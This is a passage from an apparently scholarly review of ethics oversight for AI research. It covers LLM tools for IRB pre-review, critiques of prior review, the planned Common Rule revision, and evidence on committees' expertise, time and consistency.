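LLMs have done better on narrower tasks. Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o to extract information from Japanese clinical research documents, ten times per task. Both models extracted the research design and the participants' risks and benefits accurately every time. For the research aims and background, GPT-4 was fully accurate in three of the ten runs and GPT-4o in eight.

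GPT-4o's output depended heavily on the prompt. With detailed instructions, it listed the same two benefits to participants in every run. With a simple prompt, it listed between three and eight, and sometimes counted compensation for injury or the protection of personal data as a benefit. A committee that relied on summaries from the simple prompt could overestimate how much participants would benefit. The output also contained small errors with serious implications, such as shortening "trastuzumab BS" to "trastuzumab", which drops the part of the name that distinguishes one version of a cancer drug from another. A single evaluator judged all the output.

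*Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot checked participant information sheets from six clinical trials. The models answered 32 standard questions based on guidance from the Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England. Two reviewers marked the answers without knowing which model had written them, and Claude was the most accurate.

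Screening has also moved closer to everyday use. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh tested models from OpenAI and Google on applications to the committee that reviews animal experiments. The models checked for common errors, and human experts then reviewed every application. Hosseini and colleagues report that, on average, at least 80% of the flagged errors were real. The models had trouble with information in tables, such as the classification of pain and distress.

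In *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* (October 2026), Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues, employees of the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim and a partner firm, used an LLM to help review whether consent forms from past trials allowed researchers to reuse the data. The answer depends largely on a form's wording, so a person can check the LLM's answer against the text.

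Critics quoted by Zhao worry about commercial IRBs, companies that review studies for a fee. Such a company can handle more studies if it reviews each one faster, so it has a financial reason to use a screening tool instead of reading carefully.

### LLMs trained on a committee's own decisions

Porsdam Mann and colleagues believe that general-purpose chatbots know too little about the institutions they would serve. They propose that each IRB build its own LLM in several steps:

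1. The institution collects laws, policies, past applications, minutes and decision letters.
2. It chooses an existing model, which may be a smaller open one that runs on its own servers.
3. It trains the model further, first on IRB work in general and then on its own records.
4. It connects the model to a searchable library of rules and past decisions, so that answers draw on actual documents.
5. It tests the model before use, partly by comparing its recommendations with earlier decisions.
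6. It audits the model afterwards and uses the board's corrections to improve it.

The finished model would screen applications and suggest whether each was exempt or needed expedited or full review. It would also write a preliminary report that tentatively weighed risks and benefits, and warn members when a proposed decision departed from the board's precedents. Members could ask it questions during their discussions. People would still make the final decision, although Grohmann reads an earlier version of the proposal as a step towards partial or complete automation.

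The strongest argument for this plan is that many boards have no searchable record of their decisions, so they cannot easily treat similar studies alike. The search function alone would help, and a member could open the old decision and judge whether it was fair to compare the two studies.

Training the model to imitate old decisions is riskier. If a committee has been unfair to a particular kind of research, such as studies based on interviews, the model may learn to be unfair too. It would also learn the limits of the committee's remit, so a model trained on an American IRB's records would learn to ignore long-range effects. Porsdam Mann and colleagues recommend audits for bias, but an audit that compares the model's decisions with the committee's will miss faults that they share.

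Porsdam Mann and colleagues also think that newer "reasoning" LLMs are easier to check because they write out intermediate steps that reviewers can examine. Grohmann replies that these steps do not always match how the model reached its answer. Reviewers can still check whether the written argument is sound, but they cannot be sure that it shows how the model reached its recommendation.

Hosseini and colleagues would not use AI for the most sensitive judgements, because committees weigh values and members must answer for the results. They see more promise in using an LLM after people have finished their review, to look for inconsistencies and overlooked issues. Members would then have to form their own views first, whereas under the *Chat-IRB?* plan they could begin with the model's preliminary report, which may shape what they notice.

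### Judging the answers without an agreed standard

To test an LLM, researchers need something to compare its answers with. Ethics review has no agreed standard for a good report, and human committees often disagree with one another, so researchers have used very different standards.

Shin, Bhat and Ramanathan (2025), in *Large Language Models for Clinical Trial Protocol Assessments*, used LLMs both to review the statistical plans of clinical trials (GPT-4o) and to assess those reviews against a set of criteria (ChatGPT and Grok).

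| Test | Models | Material | Who or what judged the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan, second test | ChatGPT, Poe Assistant, Google Bard | Ten IRB scenarios | No assessment of quality |
| Goldberg and colleagues | GPT-4 | 234 checklist submissions | Authors' opinions |
| Fukataki and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-4o | Japanese clinical research documents | One evaluator, using the original text |
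| *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot | Information sheets from six trials | Two blinded reviewers, using national guidance |
| Hey and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | One social media proposal | Comparison with two ethicists |
| Grohmann | Claude Sonnet 4 | 25 fictional proposals | Whether the report found the planted problem |
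| Shin and colleagues | GPT-4o | Trial plans for 15 treatments | ChatGPT and Grok |

The most trustworthy comparisons concern facts a person can check, such as whether an information sheet follows official guidance. They show that LLMs can help with screening but provide little evidence of how well LLMs weigh a study's harm against its value.

Expert panels offer a partial way to check LLMs' answers. *Navigating the ethical landscape of scholarly publishing* (2026) compares answers from the LLMs Gemini and DeepSeek with those of experts from the Committee on Publication Ethics, a body that advises journals. Both models identified most of the issues in real disputes over authorship. A similar panel could review a few dozen AI research protocols, and its members' disagreements would show how much variation to tolerate from an LLM.

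Newer models have replaced those in the table. By December 2026 the strongest public models were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so some of the recorded weaknesses are probably out of date. GPT-4o already made fewer mistakes than GPT-4 in the Japanese test. The NeurIPS tool read only the first 15,000 words of a long paper and ignored figures, limits that current models need not have. But a better model will not settle what a good review is, or who should weigh a benefit to patients against a risk to people outside the study.

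### Invented facts, cultural bias and confidential protocols

Hosseini and colleagues explain that an invented fact can do more damage in an ethics application than in a published paper because applications usually stay confidential. Other scientists can read a paper and have the journal retract it, but a wrong drug dose or a missing side effect in an application may go unnoticed until someone is hurt. They mention Ellen Roche, who died in a trial at Johns Hopkins University after researchers and the IRB failed to review the earlier literature on the drug adequately. AI was not involved in that case, but an LLM that reads only abstracts, or cites studies that do not exist, could lead a team into a similar mistake.

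Connecting a model to reliable documents reduces this risk, but Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept that some risk always remains. Someone must check the output, and Hosseini and colleagues point out that careful checking could use up the time the tool saved. They also cite a preliminary review of 42 AI applications meant to help with IRB work, in which only five could describe what an IRB does, what it reviews and what informed consent normally requires.

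Cultural bias is harder to detect, because biased advice may be factually correct. Hey and colleagues cite evidence of such bias in LLMs' answers to moral questions. EthicAlly draws mainly on Western codes of research ethics, and Grohmann has not established how well it handles other ethical traditions or languages other than English and German. Such a tool might recommend getting a signature from each participant in a community where people expect to discuss taking part together first.

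Porsdam Mann and colleagues would address this by training models on local decisions. That could work at a university with decades of records, but a country setting up its first committee has none and may need the most help. Mori, Watanabe and Kosugi explored a simpler option in *Exploring ethical considerations in medical research* (2025). They used ChatGPT-3.5 as a partner for discussing ethical issues because committee members are in short supply.

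Uniform advice is a related problem. Two ethicists who see a project differently will catch different things, as the Sephora study showed. If thousands of teams consult the same few models, they may all overlook the same harm. Hosseini and colleagues add that an applicant might write an application with one company's LLM and a committee might review it with another model from the same company, which could produce overly favourable assessments. A committee can reduce this risk by using a model from a different developer, but developers may train their models on much of the same text.

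Protocols also contain information that researchers have promised to protect. An application may name the participants' tribe or workplace, which the published paper will leave out. A team that pastes the application into a commercial chatbot may break its promise before the study begins. EthicAlly requires users to confirm that they have removed identifying information and understand that the model runs outside the EU. Grohmann considers this acceptable for a prototype but inadequate for a full service.

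A model on the institution's own servers offers better protection, but Hosseini and colleagues warn that the cost of the necessary staff and computers could cancel out the savings. Grohmann expects open models to make running a model locally easier, because their performance on standard tests is approaching that of commercial ones. A shared national service could spread the cost among small institutions.

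### Who does the thinking

Even a tool that gave accurate and confidential advice might leave researchers less able to judge harm for themselves. Hey and colleagues consider this risk low, because most researchers in their field do so little ethical reflection that they have little of this ability to lose. They accept that only evidence can show whether such tools would lead to more ethical research or less.

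Hosseini and colleagues take the risk more seriously. They argue that an application should reflect the team's own understanding of the moral issues and its own plan for handling them. If an LLM writes it, the text may be better while the researchers know less about the risks they are about to impose. Disclosing the use of AI does not solve this. An author who discloses AI help with a paper is still responsible for its content, but a team that discloses AI help with an application may still not have planned for the risks.

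Some existing tools come close to doing the thinking for researchers. Hosseini and colleagues describe IRB Draft Generator, which takes a short description of a study, its hypothesis, its design and the criteria for choosing participants, then searches the medical literature and drafts a protocol. *ConfReady* (Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues, 2025) presents an assistant that helps authors respond to the ethics checklist for conferences on language technology, and describes the checklist as an opportunity for authors to reflect on their work. An assistant could support that reflection by pointing to a passage the authors had forgotten, or replace it by supplying an answer they merely approve.

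Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge that committee members may also examine a proposal less closely if they believe that an AI system has already done most of the work. Their remedies include training, reminders that the output does not replace human judgement, and clear rules on when the members' view prevails. Hosseini and colleagues doubt that having a person in the process is enough. They cite AI-assisted papers that journals later retracted, even though authors, editors and reviewers had all handled them.

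The order of work matters for researchers as much as for committees. The team that wants to detect depression from typing could first write down who might misuse its model and what it will do about this, then ask one or two LLMs what is missing. It would have to decide for itself which of the suggested harms were real, and could compare its reasons with a colleague's. If it started with the LLM's list, it might never discover that it had overlooked employers as possible misusers.

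## The case for less prior review

Tools that draft and screen applications make sense only if researchers should have to submit applications. Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that the United States should abandon the IRB system. Zachary Schrag, a historian at George Mason University, traces in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) how rules written for medical experiments came to govern interviews and observation. Neither book is about AI, but much AI research resembles the low-risk work for which the case against review is strongest.

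### Certain costs and doubtful benefits

Schneider judges IRBs as he would any other regulator, by asking whether they do more good than harm. The harms include delayed studies, altered designs, and projects that researchers drop or never propose. If a new medical treatment would save 1,000 lives a year, starting its trial six months late could lead to about 500 deaths that the treatment would have prevented. Nobody can identify those patients, whereas a participant injured in a study can be identified and may sue. A board therefore has more reason to fear approving a bad study than delaying a good one.

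Critics of review often cite a project in Michigan's intensive care units, where staff followed a short checklist to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters. Infections fell by about two thirds. The IRB at Johns Hopkins University, whose researchers led the project, had treated it as exempt. In 2007 the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the HHS office that oversees IRBs, objected, and data collection stopped for a time. The hospitals could have adopted the checklist without IRB review, but the Common Rule became an issue because researchers were measuring the results.

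The same could happen with AI. A hospital can buy software that ranks patients by urgency and switch it on in every ward. If its doctors instead try two versions in alternate weeks and publish the comparison, they are probably doing human subjects research, so the hospital faces a heavier burden for checking whether the software works than for using it unchecked.

Schneider doubts that IRBs do much for the people they are meant to protect. Waeiss and colleagues, who want more ethical reflection, also see no strong evidence that compliance protects participants. Molly Klote, who ran OHRP for six months until HHS dismissed her in July 2025, had similar doubts about parts of the 2018 rule. She told Defino (2025), in *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule*, that many of the changes, such as requiring a single IRB to review a study conducted at several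 institutions, rested on expert opinion and that "no one has collected data on any of these."

The lack of data does not prove Schneider right. If injuries are rare after decades of review, research may be safe even without review, or review may be working. Researchers who expect a board to read their protocol may leave out their worst ideas, and no record would show it. The estimate of lives lost also assumes that the trial succeeds, that no other team finds the answer first, and that only the IRB is delaying the start.

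Klote planned to get better evidence from randomised trials of different rules. Health systems could run the trials because federal agencies can waive parts of the Common Rule, and regulators could base the next revision on the results. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had verbally agreed to fund a coordinator for five years. After her dismissal, Klote doubted that OHRP had enough staff to take on anything new.

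### Rules written for medicine

Schrag complains that medical researchers and bioethicists repeatedly excluded social scientists from the rule-making and ignored the ethical traditions of other disciplines. As a result, the rules can be wrong about what counts as harm. A doctor should not injure a patient for the sake of knowledge, but a historian who interviews police officers about misconduct may rightly damage a police chief's reputation. Likewise, if engineers tell a researcher how their company released a faulty medical model, the managers responsible may suffer, and exposing them is part of the study's value.

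Regulators have accepted some of this criticism. The revised Common Rule no longer counts oral history as research, and it exempts more surveys and interviews. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin objected when officials first proposed the wider exemptions. Such studies "are not physically invasive, but they may be intrusive," she told reporters, according to the bioethics news site BioEdge. Her point applies more strongly to AI, because a chatbot that interviews people about a bereavement can ask follow-up questions for hours, and there may be no human interviewer to notice their distress.

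Schrag's argument is stronger for research on existing data. Criteria about consent and the fair selection of subjects are of little use to a team that sorts a million anonymous product reviews by topic. A board that reviews such a project has less time for the chatbot interviews.

### Prior approval as censorship

Schneider argues that IRBs are censors, and that they do their damage in universities, where censorship matters most. A researcher may need a board's permission to ask an adult a question that a journalist could ask freely. The board can rewrite the question, and no university official can approve a study that the board has refused.

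Defenders of prior review can answer that studies often involve more than asking questions, and that a scholar's freedom to inquire does not include a right to deceive people or experiment on them without their agreement. This is a good reply for the forum study, in which a chatbot covertly argues with users about rent control, but a weak one for a short survey of adults who know what they are agreeing to.

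The charge of censorship is most serious against proposals to widen what committees consider. If American IRBs could count a study's possible effect on public policy as a risk, a board might refuse research on immigration or policing because its members disliked where the findings could lead. China's special category for AI systems that mobilise public opinion shows how far such a power could reach. Supporters of wider review can reduce this danger by letting reviewers raise concerns without the power to block research. Stanford's ESR, for example, advises the funder, which makes the decision.

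### When AI should raise scrutiny

The sceptics' position implies that the use of AI should not by itself bring a study under closer review. If a board would exempt a survey whose answers two students sort by hand, it should normally exempt the same survey when an LLM sorts them. Some participants in the Oxford workshop also feared excessive scrutiny. As researchers come to use LLMs for everyday tasks such as transcription, a rule requiring closer review of any study that uses AI would cover almost everything, and reviewers would have less time for the dangerous cases.

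But AI can change the risk of a study while its procedure looks the same. The survey answers may now go to a company's servers. A model may work out who wrote an anonymous answer. If the LLM also talks to participants, it may tell them things that nobody on the team wrote or checked. A short form could ask about each of these directly:

- Where will the data go?
- What could the system infer about people?
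- Will it interact with them?

A team that can answer all three questions without raising a concern needs committee review no more than a team using a spreadsheet does.

### Exemptions and proportionate review

Most critics of IRBs need not go as far as Schneider. Proportionate review keeps prior approval but matches the level of scrutiny to the risk, and the 2018 version of the Common Rule moved in this direction. According to HHS's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), its drafters wanted to protect subjects better while "reducing burden, delay, and ambiguity for investigators". The medical writer Kusterbeck reports that they widened the exemptions and stopped requiring annual review of studies that had expedited approval.

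Some of the changes directly affect AI research. The exemption for secondary research used to cover only records that already existed, but it now also covers data collected later, according to training slides from Teachers College, Columbia University. A team working under the medical privacy rules can therefore keep training a model on new hospital records. Two new exemptions rely on broad consent, in which people agree once to future studies of a general type. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the IRB then does only a limited review, which includes checking that a new study falls within that consent.

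Exemption saves less time than researchers might expect. At the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, an exempt study still gets some IRB oversight, according to the university's *Revised Common Rule to Bring Welcome Changes to Exempt Status Research Categories*. Teachers College does not let researchers declare their own studies exempt. Many people are unsure whether they need approval. "When is IRB approval required?" was a common question in the emails OHRP received between 2020 and 2024, according to its *February/March Newsletter* (2026).

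Klote had developed an online tool at the VA that takes staff through a series of branching questions, determines whether a project counts as research, and sends it to the right office. Projects that are not research go to quality managers, who should know about them anyway. Klote was adapting the tool for studies funded by HHS when she lost her job, and the work stopped. Such a tool would treat similar projects alike and leave a record, though it would depend on honest answers.

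She also wanted a new exemption for research on how to get proven treatments into everyday use, a process she said can take 17 years. She suspected that limited IRB review did not work, but would not change it without data because any change by OHRP has large effects on institutions.

### Liability after the fact

A more radical alternative is to let researchers proceed without prior review and hold them responsible for any harm. The law largely treats journalists and drivers this way. Liability burdens only the few studies that hurt someone. It also means a court can look at what happened, so a committee doesn't have to guess beforehand.

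Liability works only if the injured person knows about the study, can prove that it caused the harm, and can find someone to pay. AI research makes all of this difficult. Forum users who argued with a chatbot may never learn that they did. A job applicant rejected because of her typing could hardly trace the decision to a paper published five years earlier. If a model slightly worsens the treatment of 50,000 patients, few will be harmed enough to justify a lawsuit. American courts have also generally held that the Common Rule does not create a right to sue.

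Universities and funders could reduce some of these weaknesses. Universities could require researchers to tell people afterwards that they had been studied, and could publish a register of projects, as Oxford plans to do internally. Funders could withdraw money from teams that broke their promises. But each remedy would bring back some of the paperwork that liability was supposed to remove, and none would help a patient harmed by a company that reused a published method.

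### The planned revision of the Common Rule

HHS intends to move some way towards the sceptics' position. Its plan appears in the 2026 edition of the government's regulatory agenda, a list of rules that agencies expect to work on over the next year. The government posted the agenda online on 3 July, according to LeadingAge's *Federal Register Publication of the 2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda* (2026). APLU's *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026), compiled by an association of public universities, gives the title of the HHS entry (RIN 0937-AA16) as "Human Research Protections: Exemptions and Clarifying Provisions Related to Institutional Review Board Oversight".

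The entry is at the "Proposed Rule Stage". The Regulatory Information Service Center's *Introduction to the Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026) uses this label when an agency's next step is either to publish a proposed rule or to close the public comment period on one. For the Common Rule, the next step was to publish a proposed rule. HHS was still working on the proposal when the commentator Allison Gill wrote about it on 20 September, and no wording of the new exemptions was available in early October. The agenda does not bind HHS to a timetable, and HHS may withdraw the plan. It says only that it is "considering" the revision. The 2018 version applies until HHS publishes a proposal, takes comments and issues a final rule.

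*Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026) quotes parts of the entry, in which HHS argues that the present rules no longer suit modern research and that protections should focus on high-risk activities. HHS also wants to clarify "undue influence", meaning improper pressure or inducement to take part, as when doctors recruit their own patients. Gill reads this as an attack on informed consent. A new definition could weaken informed consent, but the quoted passages do not include one.

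*The Trump Administration Plans to Ease Oversight of Human Research* (Blizovsky, 2026), a Hebrew article on the Israeli science site Hayadan, reports that HHS concedes some studies would receive less oversight and institutions might apply the changes differently. Blizovsky asks what existing exemptions and expedited review lack, and how HHS could provide it without leaving risk assessment to people who want the study finished quickly.

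For AI research, the planned flexibility for "de minimis" (trivial) protocol changes may matter as much as the exemptions. The team whose chatbot helps people with a budgeting puzzle would like to switch to a newer LLM without waiting for the IRB. This would change only one line of the protocol, but the new model may give different advice or be more persuasive, so HHS would need to clarify whether the switch counts as trivial. Wider exemptions would make less difference to work on public or anonymised data, most of which already avoids full review.

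The agenda lists the plan under HHS alone, but 16 departments and agencies issued the 2017 revision together. If the others kept the old text, a university might have to apply different exemptions to different grants. COGR, an association of more than 230 research institutions, has asked HHS to remove inconsistencies between agencies' rules on human subjects.

HHS is also trying to speed up clinical trials through Operation TrialBlazer, which it announced in June 2026. Most of the programme consists of proposals and voluntary pilots, and HHS had not set a date for its planned roundtable on IRB reform, according to Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access Payment* (2026). HHS cites Australia, where early trials begin within 70 days of the final protocol. Australia is an awkward model for critics of ethics review because, although its notification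 system spares most sponsors a full assessment by the drug regulator, an ethics committee must still approve the trial.

### A poor committee or no committee

Defenders of prior review usually begin with the abuses that led to it. One of these, the Tuskegee study, is also a warning about relying on liability, because the survivors and the families of the dead did not obtain a settlement until 1974, more than forty years after the study began. Sceptics can fairly reply that a panel of experts looked at the study in 1969 and allowed it to continue. Review by the researchers' own profession was not enough, which is one reason for review boards to include members from outside science and outside the institution.

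Even a mediocre IRB does some useful things that don't require great judgment. It makes the team write down its plan before anyone can be hurt, keeps records that a regulator can inspect, and can suspend a study when complaints arrive. Participants who have signed a consent form know whom to contact. In the forum study, where nobody has signed anything, the board may be the only body outside the team that knows about the experiment. Without it, the users' protection would depend entirely on researchers who need the experiment to succeed.

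A poor committee can be worse than none if its approval reassures a team that would otherwise have worried, or if it delays harmless work. Both problems are most likely in research on existing data, where the board has little to examine and may never ask what the model is for. Prior review is most worth keeping where researchers deceive people, intervene in their lives or study those who cannot easily refuse. For surveys of willing adults and work on anonymous data, a short registration form would usually be enough. Universities could then examine a random sample of the registered studies each year to see how often researchers had misjudged the risk and whether anyone had come to harm.

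## Whether committees have the expertise, time and consistency

Supporters of wider ethics review assume that committees could judge the risks of an AI project if they had some training and a specialist panel to consult. Critics such as Schneider expect delay and arbitrary decisions. Both predictions depend on how committees work now. Some researchers have interviewed applicants or committee members, and others have sent the same study to several committees and compared their responses. Most of the interviews concern AI, but the comparisons come from health research that did not use it.

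### What committees ask about AI projects

Samuel, Chubb and Derrick (2021), in *Boundaries Between Research Ethics and Ethical Research Use*, interviewed 18 researchers who use AI to study population health, ten in the United Kingdom and eight in Canada. All of them had thought carefully about privacy, and some described research ethics as little more than handling data properly. One had no serious ethical concerns, mainly because the data was anonymous.

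Their committees seemed to take a similar view. Only two interviewees mentioned a committee asking for information about the AI software. Another said that committees were happy for a team to apply AI once the data was anonymous. One recalled a joint meeting of a medical and a behavioural board where the behavioural members were nervous about surveillance. The medical members saw no problem, pointing out that nobody would receive an experimental drug.

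Samuel and colleagues suggest that committees' questions taught researchers to equate research ethics with data governance. But the researchers may have made this connection simply because 16 of the 18 worked at least partly with existing data sets, where privacy is an obvious concern whatever a committee asks. The study also relies on applicants' memories, and a committee may discuss an algorithm at length without mentioning it to the applicant.

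Most interviewees accepted that committees knew little about AI, and many did not mind. One argued that the choice between two algorithms need not concern a board unless the algorithm feeds into a decision. This is reasonable for a team that maps past flu outbreaks. But when a model will rank patients, a choice that looks technical can determine who receives worse care. The chest X-ray models, for example, performed worst for old women. A committee that asks only about anonymity will not learn whether the team has tested for such a gap. Some interviewees did worry about this, and one thought that committees scrutinized AI studies less than conventional ones because members did not fully understand the techniques.

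### How researchers separate ethics from social impact

The same interviewees regarded research ethics as a routine procedure with a form and a committee. They treated the effects of their work on society as a separate category, which one called "fuzzy", and generally thought these effects were outside a committee's responsibility. Yet these effects worried them more. One had developed software to simplify health information for patients and found that it removed critical details. Another imagined an algorithm that decides which town should get Ebola vaccines, where the ethical choice depends on an assumption that the programmer did not notice making.

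British committees may consider a study's social value, so a legal exclusion like the American one cannot fully explain this division. Repealing the American exclusion would let IRBs ask about downstream harm, but researchers who think of ethics as data protection might have little to say.

When Samuel and colleagues asked directly, every interviewee accepted some responsibility for how others would use the research. Several took this to mean checking that the model works, making its results explainable or publishing the code. They also described pressures against doing so. Funders preferred new methods to validating old ones, and some computer science journals did not ask where a model's data came from. Several interviewees wanted outside oversight of health AI beyond the clinic. One thought committees worked well enough within institutions, but that someone should also review projects together,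 because a committee judges each one separately.

A smaller study at an Australian university reached a more favourable conclusion about committees. Its researchers searched the university's database for AI-related applications submitted since 2015, obtained eleven and interviewed five applicants. Some applicants said the process had made them stop and think, and the researchers concluded that existing committees can support ethical reflection on AI. But one applicant felt there was no ethical decision to make, only rules to follow, and another doubted that the process addressed AI's implications for society as a whole. The study covered only projects that had gone to a committee, and only applicants who agreed to share their applications, so it could not reveal problems in AI research that was never reviewed.

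### A prompt to consider ethics

Computer security researchers have a similar difficulty with committees, since they often test live systems without recruiting participants. For *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) interviewed 24 security and privacy researchers, most of them in the United States and Europe, and examined all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024.

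Review boards were the most common prompt for the interviewees to consider ethics, but few described them as a prompt to think deeply. Most boards lacked the expertise to advise on technical designs and usually did not examine them in detail. One interviewee had seen authors tell a board as little as possible to get an easy approval. Others valued the process, including one whose board had asked for things the team had not thought of.

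The researchers interviewed tended to do their harder thinking about ethics with colleagues, while a project was still taking shape. One consulted network operators, lawyers and senior members of the field before scanning large parts of the internet. Several had dropped ideas because they could find no acceptable way to carry them out. These accounts support the argument that researchers are best placed to prevent harm, but the interviewees had all agreed to talk about ethics and probably cared about it more than most researchers.

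The published papers are less encouraging. Of the 1,154 papers, 839 did not discuss ethics. Many of these were theoretical or proposed better system designs, and a paper may leave out discussions that its authors had. Still, discussion of ethics was much more common in research within the scope of ethics review. Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 discussed ethics and all but 17 mentioned approval by a review board. Only 52 of the other papers mentioned a board. Boards may therefore have taught security researchers to report how they treat participants but done little to make them consider other people.

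### What committee members say about their own expertise

Committee members in Tanzania acknowledged limits on what they could judge. Haule, Mloka and Aboud (2026), in *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, interviewed 15 members and ten heads of administrative staff from ten health research committees between October 2023 and June 2024. One head of staff said the office could make sure forms were complete, but evaluating an algorithm for fairness or bias was "beyond our capacity". Another said it was nearly impossible to follow an AI study after approval.

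The committees' written procedures did not mention AI, so staff had to interpret general rules, and most of their training concerned clinical trials. The 15 members included five doctors, three lawyers and one information technologist. Committees often turned to outside experts, but had to find and schedule them, and reviews were delayed when nobody was available. A specialist panel like the one Oxford is setting up would meet this need only if its members had time to answer.

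Some of the problems had little to do with AI. One member said that protocols could go unreviewed for two to three months because the committee lacked funds, and another said that it could not meet regularly without money for members' stipends. Such a committee needs funding before it needs training in machine learning. Haule and colleagues conclude that AI adds to the existing burdens, and their interviewees felt that it did, but the study did not compare how long AI and conventional protocols took to review.

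The wider literature seems to confirm that committees are unprepared. Bouhouita-Guermech, Gogognon and Bélisle-Pipon (2023), in *Specific challenges posed by artificial intelligence in research ethics*, screened 657 articles and reviewed 28 published between 2016 and 2021. They concluded that committees were not equipped to evaluate AI research adequately. Their criteria allowed commentaries and editorials as well as studies. Much of what they report about committees' preoccupation with privacy comes from the interviews by Samuel and colleagues, so it should not count as a separate finding.

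Committees may have gaps in expertise even on data, supposedly their strongest subject. *Research ethics and artificial intelligence for global health* (Shaw, Ali and colleagues, 2024) cites American research that found committees under-prepared to review data-sharing plans in AI health projects, and South African research that found members varied in how well they understood the rules on sharing large sets of health data. If these gaps exist, the focus on privacy that researchers describe does not guarantee that committees handle it well.

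Aucouturier and Grinbaum (2025) warn in *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics* that reviewers who do not understand AI tend to either overestimate or underestimate its ethical problems. More training could therefore make committees stricter with some AI projects and more relaxed about others.

The expertise a board needs also varies with the project. Kusterbeck (2026), in *Research Ethics Boards/IRBs May Have Gaps in Expertise*, reports a study which found that boards generally know enough to review most types of research, but may need new members or consultants for complex and emerging fields. An ordinary board can probably review a survey that uses an LLM to sort the answers, but is much less likely to know whether a model trained on records from one hospital will work at another.

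### How much time a protocol gets

In England, 67 committees review research in the National Health Service and some related fields under the Health Research Authority. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, report that each has up to 18 members and considers about six studies in a four-hour monthly meeting. That is about 40 minutes per study. If members spent another ten minutes on each study discussing its effects on society, the meeting would last an hour longer or a study would have to wait until the next month.

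A 40-minute discussion among 18 members takes 12 hours of their combined time, not counting the reading beforehand. Few of these hours appear in a budget. A board member in Addis Ababa, quoted in *Composition and capacity of Institutional Review Boards*, said that ethics review was not a full-time position and that members did it in addition to their other responsibilities.

Estimates of the total time are rough. *Time and costs of the ethics approval process for retrospective studies* puts the work of ethics approval for one study of existing records in Hanover, Germany, at 8.5 to 18.5 hours. The German team assumed that the researcher would spend four to ten hours writing the application, and the AI model Gemini estimated that the committee would spend 4.5 to 8.5 hours. The example is still relevant because much medical AI research also relies on existing records.

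The number of applications can rise quickly even without AI. *Characterization of Factors Predicting a Favorable Opinion of Research Applications* reports that a committee in La Rioja, Spain, received 41 applications in 2019 and 84 in 2020. The committee approved 45% of the 125 at the first review and rejected 7%, and the other 48% needed at least two reviews. In an international survey, *Research ethics review during the COVID-19 pandemic*, more than half of the respondents said their committees received more protocols during the pandemic. The Australian university, by contrast, handled 600 to 700 applications a year, spread over several committees and faculty reviewers. A single national figure for workload would therefore hide large differences.

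Kerasidou and colleagues observe that committees increasingly have to review AI protocols in many fields, from biomedicine to education. Oxford's planned register should show how fast the number of AI protocols is growing there, though its total will depend heavily on whether it includes everyday uses of LLMs such as transcription.

### Delay from deliberation and delay from repetition

Review by one committee can be fairly quick. For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (2016), Gale, Hyde and Modi submitted a trial protocol to 12 British committees. The median time from meeting to final decision was 14 working days, and the slowest committee took 33, excluding days spent waiting for the researchers to reply. An interviewee in the security study complained of three-month waits for a first response, but those waits began at submission rather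 than at the meeting, so the figures are not directly comparable.

Many of the longest delays come from having several committees review the same study. *IRB challenges in multisite studies*, a paper about an Irish study of ageing, cites an estimate that multiple reviews delayed one national project by six to eight months. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* describes a study of the genetics of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Approval took more than a month in nine countries, and the researchers calculate that if those countries had been as quick as the others, the study's sites would have gained a combined 74 months of recruitment in its first two years.

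*Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India* reports a survey in which only 21% of researchers and 31% of committee members wanted to keep separate reviews at every site. A single designated committee would save time without reviewing a project any less closely, although Klote's complaint about missing data applies here too. But delays caused by duplication are a poor reason to abolish prior review or to stop a committee from asking an extra question about an algorithm.

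### The same study before several committees

Gale and colleagues designed their submission as an experiment on ethical review. The proposed trial would compare two common practices for premature babies who need a blood transfusion: stopping milk feeds during the transfusion or continuing them. The Health Research Authority arranged for 12 committees to receive the same application without telling their members that others had it. Nine approved the trial and three refused.

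All three refusals concerned consent. The researchers wanted to enrol every eligible baby unless the parents opted out, and nine committees raised concerns about this. Most of them eventually accepted it, but three refused because they considered such consent invalid, and discussion with the researchers did not resolve the disagreement. Ten committees also objected to a passage suggesting that babies in the trial might be safer than babies outside it, but discussion resolved this and no committee refused because of it.

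The Health Research Authority also runs exercises called Shared Ethical Debates, in which many committees review the same real application. Trace and Kolstoe analysed two of them, along with the minutes from the trial of premature babies. One application proposed to treat recurrent urinary infections with Chinese herbal medicine, and the other to study "safer sleep boxes" for newborns who share a bed with a parent. A provisional opinion in the table means the committee asked for changes before it would approve the study.

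| Study | Committees | Decisions | Chance that two committees agreed | Average consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding premature babies | 12 | 9 approved, 3 refused | 59% | 0.32 |
| Herbal medicine | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 refused | 49% | 0.23 |
| Sleep boxes | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 refused | 61% | 0.35 |

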